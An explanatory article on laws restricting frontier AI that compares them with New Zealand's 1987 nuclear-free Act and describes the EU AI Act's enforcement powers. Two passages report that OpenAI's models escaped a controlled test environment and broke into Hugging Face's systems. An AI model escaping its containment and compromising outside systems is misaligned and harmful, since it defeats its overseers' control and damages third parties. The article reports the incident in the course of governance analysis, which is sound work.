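# National laws that restrict the development and deployment of frontier AI

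## What a statutory restriction on AI is

A statutory restriction on artificial intelligence is a law, passed by a legislature, that forbids, delays or sets conditions on the development or release of AI systems. Most of the recent debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Several legislatures have enacted laws that require these companies to publish safety plans or manage the risks of their models. By late 2026 none had banned artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most domains, although members of the British Parliament and the US Congress had introduced bills to ban it. New Zealand faced a comparable choice in 1987, when its parliament banned nuclear weapons from the country while larger states kept theirs.

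### Training, weights and computing power

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input, such as a typed question, to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict pieces of text or other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of errors, repeating this for weeks or months. Anyone who has the finished weights can also train them a little further for a special purpose, which is called fine-tuning.

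Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, it is commonly approximated as six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations. This is just below the compute threshold in the American superintelligence bill, whose House version generally counts a system as "advanced" from 10^25 operations upwards, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip of the kind AI companies bought in bulk in 2023 and 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. A project of that size needs a data centre, a large supply of electricity and a chip supplier,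 all of which a government can find.

Running a model after training takes far less computation, about two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10^11 in the example. The weights would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, and no later order can reliably recall the copies. A law that applies after training may therefore have to control copies of a file instead of the few large sites where training happens.

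### Statutes, promises, orders and treaties

A statute binds every person and company within the legislature's jurisdiction, including those who opposed it and companies founded after it passes. Regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations of the American superintelligence bill would carry up to 20 years in prison. A later legislature can repeal a statute, even a "permanent" ban, which is one with no end date. Courts can also strike a statute down in countries where judges have that power. In the United States, a federal law can also displace a state law, which lawyers call preemption.

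An executive order is weaker on each count. It directs government agencies, it rests on powers the president already has under existing statutes or the constitution, and the next president can revoke it unilaterally. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Trump's own orders have kept cooperation voluntary. One of June 2026 created a process by which developers may share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard.

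Treaties bind the states that join them, and they usually bind companies only once a state has written the obligation into its own law. Enforcement against a state depends on inspection and on pressure from other states. A state can usually withdraw from a treaty; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice.

A company's promise binds only that company, and only for as long as it wishes. The same is true of voluntary agreements with a government, such as the White House Accord of September 2026. Anthropic's case shows most clearly how such a promise can end. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under that policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready, and it would stop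 if they were late. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original undertaking to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate mitigations were not in place before the next capability level.

Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. The total risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In a post on the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had moved against regulation,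 and that no single firm could implement some of the higher safeguards. It cited the research institute RAND's description of RAND's own top security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

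Part of the pledge remains in an appendix, where Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Both cases depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, and it acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

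Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to make these changes. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body of trustees. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now saw no value in any AI lab's safety promises.

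That last verdict is too harsh. By Anthropic's account, the policy pushed the company to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But those were safeguards that one company could adopt on its own. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the levels at which compliance might have meant stopping, so nobody learned whether it would have kept the pledge. The company concluded that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and judged their safety arguments. A statute can arrange that within one country, but governments then face the same collective action problem with each other that the companies faced.

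### Degrees of restriction

Laws on AI can be divided into five degrees of severity: disclosure, a duty to manage risk, approval before release, moratorium and prohibition. The degrees differ mainly in who has to act before a developer can build or release a model.

Under a disclosure law, a developer may build and release what it likes if it publishes certain information. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to make frontier developers write and publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk. A developer could satisfy a pure disclosure rule with a weak framework, so long as it published the framework honestly. A duty to manage risk closes that gap by requiring the developer to assess and reduce its model's dangers. The AI Act itself imposes such a duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose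 models. Even under such a duty, the developer can normally release the model first, and the authorities must show afterwards that it did too little.

Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must persuade a regulator to approve the product, much as a drug maker does. If the regulator does not respond, the product stays off the market. Executive Order 14409 excludes this kind of licensing.

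A moratorium stops everyone, however careful, until a stated date or condition. A date may arrive before anyone is ready, and a condition can let legislators prolong the pause without voting on it. The pause in the American superintelligence bill, for example, would end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, so Congress could extend it for years by withholding the department's money. A prohibition has no end date and lasts until new legislation lifts it.

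One bill can contain several degrees of restriction. The American bill would prohibit superintelligence, place a moratorium on the most advanced systems below that level and, once the moratorium ends, require approval before deployment. Reports that call it "a ban" or "a pause" describe only part of it.

### What a ban can attach to

The drafter of a restriction chooses how severe it is and whether it bans a use, a capability, an input or an act.

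Bans on uses are the most familiar restrictions. The AI Act forbids certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, regardless of the model used. Such bans leave developers free to build any system, so they do little about the main worry behind the superintelligence bills, that a system might cause harm nobody intended.

A ban on a capability applies to what a system can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. The British bill would forbid systems that can seriously damage national security through their capability to neutralise or circumvent the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. In the American bill, the main test is whether a system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Such a ban closely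 fits its purpose, because the sponsors are concerned about capability, but capability is hard to measure. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. The company backed a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, and the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. A regulator would face the same difficulty with less access to the models, and would have to defend its answer in court.

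Inputs are easier to count because purchases of chips, data centres and electricity are invoiced, and the developer can calculate training compute. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, targets data centres. The British bill is broader and would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute materially to superintelligence. However, a limit on inputs can stop a large but harmless project and miss a dangerous one that uses fewer inputs.

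Finally, a statute specifies the acts it restricts, such as training, release and possession. The American bill would forbid developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and during its moratorium nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British bill, adds "operation", which means running the system. The choice of act determines the stage at which the law applies to a model. A ban on training applies before anyone knows what the model can do. A ban on release alone lets the developer use the model inside the company, and events in 2026 suggest that this is a serious gap. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of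 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The harm occurred during testing, so a rule on release would not by itself have prevented it. A ban on possession matters mostly for weights that have leaked or that a developer has published.

### From an open letter to bills

The call for prohibition came from outside legislatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training, but the industry did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, as quoted in the institute's newsletter, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development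 will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

The open letter's proposal is a moratorium as defined above, because it includes conditions for ending the restriction. Those conditions are demanding, and the letter does not specify who would decide when they are met. This omission is harmless in an open letter and may have widened its appeal, but a statute would have to specify who decides.

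The call for a prohibition drew wide support. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives a count of over 50,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the first signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The list is evidence of broad support among public figures, but it provides little evidence of how legislators would vote.

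In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI had been lobbying legislators directly. In December 2025 it announced that more than 100 of them, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies, backed its campaign for rules on advanced AI (California Insider, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the Commons in September 2026, after that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence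 ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

The American bill followed within weeks. Its two sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Both versions went to committee in a Congress whose Republican majority had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders has said he will revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

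| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Degree of restriction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Nuclear-free zone law (1987) | Prohibition (nuclear weapons) | In force |
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Duty to manage risk; prohibition of some uses | In force, with duties phased in |
| California | SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act | Disclosure | Enacted |
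| China | Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Approval before release, through registration | In force |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Duty to manage risk | In force since January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Prohibition; restriction of precursors | Introduced September 2026; second reading listed for 13 November |
| United States | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition, moratorium and approval before release | Introduced September 2026; in committee |
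| United States | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Moratorium (an input) | Introduced March 2026 |

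## New Zealand's nuclear-free law of 1987

The dispute over New Zealand's ban on nuclear weapons was about visiting ships. The country had no nuclear weapons and no plan to build any when it passed the ban. But it belonged to ANZUS, a defence treaty with Australia and the United States that had been in force since 1952, and American warships used its ports.

### From a port policy to a statute

Opposition to nuclear weapons in New Zealand grew largely out of French testing in the Pacific, which included 41 atmospheric explosions at Mururoa atoll between 1966 and 1974. Surf Wiki's *New Zealand nuclear-free zone* reports that polls before the 1984 election found 58 per cent of New Zealanders against visits by American warships and 30 per cent in favour. That year the opposition Labour Party proposed a nuclear-free zone law. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, had a majority of one and did not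 have the support of Marilyn Waring, a member of his own party, on the issue. He called an early election and lost. His Labour successor, David Lange, barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the ports as government policy, without waiting for a statute.

The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. This practice conceals which ships are armed only if the navy applies it to all of them, because once it had declared one ship unarmed, its silence about another would suggest that ship was armed. Lange's policy therefore threatened to shut out the whole American fleet. Early in 1985 the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, a conventionally powered destroyer that could launch nuclear depth bombs. On 4 February New Zealand's government refused because of that capability, although it did not know for certain whether the ship was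 carrying any such bombs.

The United States responded by cutting off intelligence. Lange's government introduced its bill in December 1985; Papers Past's *Full text of nuclear-free N.Z. Bill* preserves the newspaper report that printed it. In August 1986 the United States formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the treaty, ten months before parliament passed the bill on 8 June 1987. The port policy and the known plan to write it into law had already caused the break by then. Te Papa's *June 1987* (2012), a page from the national museum, instead blames the Act for derailing the alliance, and Surf Wiki also places the suspension after the Act. The Act made the policy harder to reverse and did New Zealand little further harm.

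### What the Act forbids

The *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* consists mostly of schedules, which reproduce five treaties that it implements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules themselves take up about a dozen short sections and bind the Crown (the government) as well as private persons. The nuclear-free zone covers New Zealand's land, inland and internal waters, territorial sea, and the airspace above them.

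The law bans any "nuclear explosive device," which it defines as a weapon or other explosive device capable of releasing nuclear energy, whatever its purpose. The definition includes unassembled devices, so an owner cannot escape the ban by storing a bomb in pieces. It excludes a missile or aircraft that could carry such a device, so long as the two can be separated, because otherwise the ban would have covered much ordinary military equipment.

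Section 5 bans citizens and residents from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing or controlling a nuclear device within the zone, or helping anyone else do so. Outside the zone, the ban covers only citizens and residents who are servants or agents of the Crown, such as soldiers and diplomats, so a New Zealander who took a private job at an American weapons laboratory would not break it. Section 6, on stationing, bans everyone in the zone, including foreigners, from storing, installing or deploying a nuclear device, or moving one by land or through internal waters. Section 7 bans anyone from testing a nuclear device, and section 8 bans anyone from making or holding a biological weapon. The Act does not ban nuclear power stations on land, and it does not mention research.

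Breaking any of these four sections carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecution requires the consent of the Attorney-General, who in New Zealand is a government minister. The Act also created an advisory committee, chaired by the disarmament minister, with eight other members appointed by the foreign minister. The committee advises the prime minister on how to implement the law and publishes reports, but it cannot carry out inspections. *The Value of National Nuclear Free Law*, which supports the Act, suggests that such a law could extend to a country's whole exclusive economic zone and require surveillance to enforce it.

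### Ships whose owner will not answer

Parliament wrote the law so that it would not depend on the United States saying whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. Under section 9, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship to internal waters, which include the harbours, only if "satisfied that the warships will not be carrying any nuclear explosive device". The prime minister must consider all relevant information and advice, including advice on the country's strategic and security interests. Those interests can justify refusing a ship, but not admitting one that the prime minister suspects is carrying nuclear weapons.

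The Act does not require a declaration from the captain or a search of the ship. Section 13 preserves the immunities of foreign warships under international law, so New Zealand could not board one without permission. The prime minister has to judge from what is known of the ship's type, weapons and mission, and must refuse entry if any doubt remains. The ban and the American policy of not saying whether a ship carries nuclear weapons could both continue only if the visits stopped. The test is slightly looser than the one Lange's government had applied to the Buchanan, because a ship that can launch nuclear weapons may enter if the prime minister is satisfied that it is not carrying any.

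Section 10 sets the same test for military aircraft and lets the prime minister approve a whole class of them for a set period, so supply flights to Antarctica don't need case-by-case review. Section 11 bans nuclear-powered ships from internal waters outright, without any judgement by the prime minister. Section 12 exempts ships in distress, transit through international straits, and innocent passage through the territorial sea, so a nuclear-armed ship may lawfully sail past the coast within the zone. Breaching sections 9 to 11 is not an offence, so a prime minister who approves a visit on thin evidence faces voters or a court's review of the decision but cannot be imprisoned for it.

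The law's test for nuclear weapons remained in force after the dispute with the United States ended. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships, so later prime ministers could use public information to judge whether a ship was nuclear-armed, without asking the US Navy. In November 2016 an American warship visited New Zealand for the first time in 33 years. The ban on nuclear-powered ships is less flexible. When Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from Britain and the United States, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern said that New Zealand would keep them out, even though they would carry no nuclear weapons.

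### What the policy cost and achieved

The United States began calling New Zealand a "friend" rather than an ally. Muldoon called the measure the "ANZUS termination bill", although Lange never withdrew from the treaty. Trade did not suffer in the same way. According to Surf Wiki, the United States had a larger share of New Zealand's imports and exports in 1990 than in 1984, and Australia, which kept receiving American ships, agreed to closer defence ties with New Zealand in 1991. But no Japanese prime minister visited between 1982 and 1993, which Surf Wiki interprets as a sign of unease, and in 2006 American trade officials linked a possible free-trade agreement to repeal of the ship ban.

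Accounts differ on whether New Zealand had to lose its American security guarantee to keep the ban. Gerald Hensley, who headed the prime minister's department at the time, puts much of the blame on Lange. In *Friendly Fire* (2013), he says Lange let Washington believe that he would persuade his party to compromise. The political scientist Amy Catalinac argues in *Why New Zealand Took Itself out of ANZUS* (2010) that the main motive was a desire for more autonomy from a dominant ally. If Hensley is right, better diplomacy might have preserved both the ban and the alliance. If Catalinac is right, the clash was part of the purpose, and losing the guarantee looks less like a mistake.

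The law's achievements are also disputed. A supporters' history, *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone Disarmament and Arms Control Act*, credits it with ending the country's reliance on American nuclear deterrence and preparing the way for a global ban on nuclear weapons. The first claim fairly describes policy, although the Act does not mention deterrence. The second is much harder to support, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning the weapons. Jack Vowles, a political scientist in Wellington, thought the movement had allowed a "new materialism" to conquer politics in New Zealand.

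The law has survived, and the National Party, which opposed the proposal in 1984, later accepted it. Its leader John Key promised in 2006 to keep the legislation intact. A poll for an official defence inquiry in 1986 had found 92 per cent of New Zealanders opposed to nuclear weapons in the country, and 69 per cent opposed to warship visits even after the American reprisals had begun. However, Pennington (2025) reported that the National-led coalition had not appointed a disarmament minister, who is supposed to chair the law's advisory committee.

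### Other nuclear-free laws and zones

Austria's ban has a stronger legal form. A constitutional law of 1999 forbids anyone to make, store, transport, test or use nuclear weapons in the country, and bans power stations that use nuclear fission. Repealing it would take a two-thirds majority in the lower house. Austria was neutral and had no nuclear ally to offend, so the law did little harm to its foreign relations. Mongolia lies between Russia and China, and could not easily form a nuclear-weapon-free zone with its neighbours. Its law of 2000 bans nuclear weapons from its territory and applies to foreign states as well as to people and companies. Mongolia then spent years seeking recognition of its nuclear-weapon-free status, and in 2012 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty signed a declaration that they would respect it.

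The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), a regional treaty, binds all 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean. The same five powers promised in a protocol not to use nuclear weapons against those states. Eight members of the South Pacific Forum signed another regional treaty, the Treaty of Rarotonga, in 1985. Its parties promise not to make or hold nuclear weapons "anywhere inside or outside" the zone, but each may decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships. Australia could therefore sign it and go on receiving the American fleet. New Zealand's Act implements the Treaty of Rarotonga and adds the ship ban that caused the trouble.

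City councils had the least power. By 1984 more than 66 per cent of New Zealanders lived in places that had declared themselves nuclear-free. These declarations showed national politicians how many voters cared, but they had no legal force over national defence, and American ships kept coming under Muldoon. In the United States, a federal court struck down Oakland, California's nuclear-free ordinance in 1990 because it conflicted with federal powers. Local votes against data centres can have more effect because councils often control building permits.

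### The same law written for AI

New Zealand has no comparable law on AI. Its national AI strategy of July 2025 is "light-touch" and contains no regulations, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026). The 1987 Act can serve as a template for an AI law, and most of its clauses would have a rough counterpart in one.

| Clause of the 1987 Act | Counterpart for AI | What a small state could police |
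|---|---|---|
| Device, assembled or not | System above a set line of capability or training compute, including partly trained weights | Depends on the measure chosen |
| Manufacture | Training and fine-tuning | Large training runs; little of the fine-tuning |
| Stationing | Hosting weights | Commercial data centres; few private copies |
| Testing | Running a system to find out what it can do | Sites already under inspection |
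| Warship visits | Serving a model from abroad to local users | Sales and contracts; little individual use |
| Innocent passage | Encrypted traffic crossing local cables | Exempt |
| Crown agents abroad | Officials, soldiers and other state agents on foreign AI projects | Most of them, through employment and contracts |

A ban on training frontier AI could matter in New Zealand even though the country has no frontier developer. Its investment agency is courting foreign companies to build AI data centres, citing the cool climate and the scope for more renewable power, and one of those companies could train a model there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) argues, by contrast, that states without a frontier developer cannot regulate the creation of models and must instead regulate how others deploy them. To cover foreign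 companies, the drafters of a ban should copy the words "no person" from section 6 of the 1987 law, since section 5 binds only citizens and residents. They should also add fines, because the law's ten-year prison term cannot be imposed on a company. The government could police the ban because it knows where data centres are, as each needs consent from a local council or a fast-track panel, and a reporting duty could tell it which customers are running very large jobs.

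The drafters would also have to decide whether to restrict research, which the 1987 Act does not address. Africa's nuclear-free zone treaty, the Treaty of Pelindaba, forbids research on nuclear explosive devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It would also limit the scale of training, with inspectors tracking chips to verify compliance. A small country has few universities to monitor, but a research ban would restrict what people may study and publish, and New Zealand did not need one for nuclear weapons.

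Hosting a model is the counterpart of stationing a weapon. Weights are easy to hide, but serving a model to thousands of customers takes a data centre with an identifiable operator and a record of electricity use. The state could forbid that operator to host a listed system and could check its contracts. It could do little about a copy on someone's own machines. A ban on private possession would mainly let prosecutors charge people whose copies had been found by other means. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews earlier scholarship, lists the difficulty of detecting copies among the limits of the comparison, since diffuse and fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

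The clause on port visits is the hardest to apply to AI, because a foreign model's weights can stay in an overseas data centre while only questions and answers cross the border. A statute could copy section 9 and forbid a company to offer a model to New Zealanders unless a minister is satisfied that it falls below the threshold. As in 1987, a provider could withhold information and lose access to the country. The minister could also approve models by class and for a fixed period, as section 10 allows for aircraft, so that ordinary software would not need individual permission. But the captain of the Buchanan knew what weapons the ship carried, whereas a developer may not know what its own model can do. If ministers applied the word "satisfied" strictly, they might have to refuse most of the leading models; otherwise, approval would be a formality.

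Such a clause would have few precedents. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed how systems are used nearly four times as often as they addressed what systems can do. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

The government would have to enforce the ban through sellers. It could fine a provider's local subsidiary, stop its own departments from buying the service and order internet companies to block it. A determined user could still connect through a server in another country. The ban also would not stop a system abroad from breaking into New Zealand's computers, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's in July, because such an attack does not require a customer in New Zealand.

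Refusing foreign AI models would also do more harm than refusing naval visits did in 1985, because businesses use AI services every day and a navy visits only occasionally. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, has urged companies to adopt Claude, and his finance minister expects AI to help make up for 8,700 public service jobs that she plans to cut. In an interview for *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle* (Manhire, 2026), Tom Barraclough, founder of a New Zealand technology policy institute, asked whether the country has enough computers onshore to keep some AI running if its internet cables were cut. If it does not, a ban on foreign models would be very hard to sustain. American retaliation is again a worry, this time through trade. The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI* gives President Trump's readiness to use tariffs against allies as one reason for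 the government's reluctance to regulate.

The clause creating an advisory committee would be the easiest for New Zealand to copy for AI, provided the new body had technical staff. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes academics who want a national AI office or institute and doubt that countries will agree on a global pact to restrain AI. Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law scholar, told The Spinoff that New Zealand had set up its privacy commissioner's office before the privacy rules came into force. An AI office could likewise start work before parliament decides what to ban.

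Searches in 2026 found no proposal, from New Zealand or elsewhere, for a superintelligence-free zone modelled on the nuclear ones. The nearest idea is in *Beyond Deadlock* (Zając, 2022), which suggests regional bans on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Its precedent is the Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Thirteen of Latin America's 20 states, including all the region's main military powers, had endorsed a worldwide ban on such weapons, but most of the world's leading military powers had not. A regional treaty could prevent arms races between neighbours, and outside powers would have their own reasons to support it, much as they helped to keep nuclear weapons out of Africa.

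Zając concedes that a regional ban on autonomous weapons can do little to protect its members from countries outside it. He still thinks it is worthwhile, partly because these weapons do not directly harm people beyond the war zone. That reasoning does not apply to superintelligence, because its opponents fear it would harm every country, wherever it was built.

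## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass it. Under Article 2, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore follow it for the models they sell in the EU.

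The Act sets uniform rules and, according to its preamble, prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. A preamble has no binding force of its own, and national security remains a matter for the member states. But an Irish or French ban modelled on New Zealand's 1987 law would probably go before the EU's Court of Justice. A European ban on superintelligence would more likely have to be an EU law.

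Article 5 of the Act forbids certain uses of AI, and a later chapter imposes duties on the companies that supply the most capable models.

### Forbidden uses

Under Article 5, nobody may sell or use an AI system that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause significant harm, or one that scores people's social behaviour and leads to them being treated badly in unrelated settings. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or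 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Because these are bans on uses, a system far more capable than any human could comply with every line of Article 5.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in July, added two further bans that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Many ordinary image generators could produce such material, so the law specifies when a supplier is responsible. A supplier breaks the law if producing the material is the system's purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using the system to produce such material.

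This is the closest Article 5 comes to regulating capability. A superintelligence ban could likewise hold a developer responsible for what its system can foreseeably do. But no test for loss of human control is as simple as checking an image generator, which an inspector can do by typing in requests.

The Omnibus was more lenient on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and postponed the rules for them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028.

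Authorities have been slow to enforce even the original bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. According to a European Commission report, this was partly because the enforcement rules applied only from 2 August 2026 and member states were still choosing the authorities that would use them.

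### Duties for the most capable models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models itself through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and harm, for example, public health, security or society as a whole.

Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament.

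A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, many should know before training ends that a model will cross it. The company may argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

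Article 55 imposes four duties on the provider, the company that supplies the model under its own name. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

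Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. Neither the code nor the Act requires providers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### From a suspicion to a withdrawal order

An incident report from the provider, the Commission's panel of independent scientists, or the whistleblower tool described in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* might lead the AI Office to suspect that a model on sale in Europe could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The office would normally begin with an informal exchange. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance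 dialogues" its "first tool of choice".

If that fails, the Commission can formally request documents and information under Article 91, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, and the provider must give it access. In this example, the evaluators might find that the model gives usable laboratory instructions once someone gets past its filters.

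*Article 93* gives the Commission its strongest power, which it can now use. The Commission may request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers measures such as better filters and tighter access, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case.

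Article 93 makes a prior evaluation a condition for requesting mitigation measures but not for requesting a withdrawal. On the wording alone, the Commission could request a withdrawal without evaluating the model, provided this was "necessary and appropriate". Doing so would be unwise, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the company would argue in court that a milder step would have been enough.

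The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the definitions carry over to models reasonably well. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes supplied copies out of service. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, either measure would mean cutting off European customers. A recall of an open-weight model could not reach copies people had already downloaded. Both measures apply only to the EU market, so the provider could continue to sell the model in America and train its successor.

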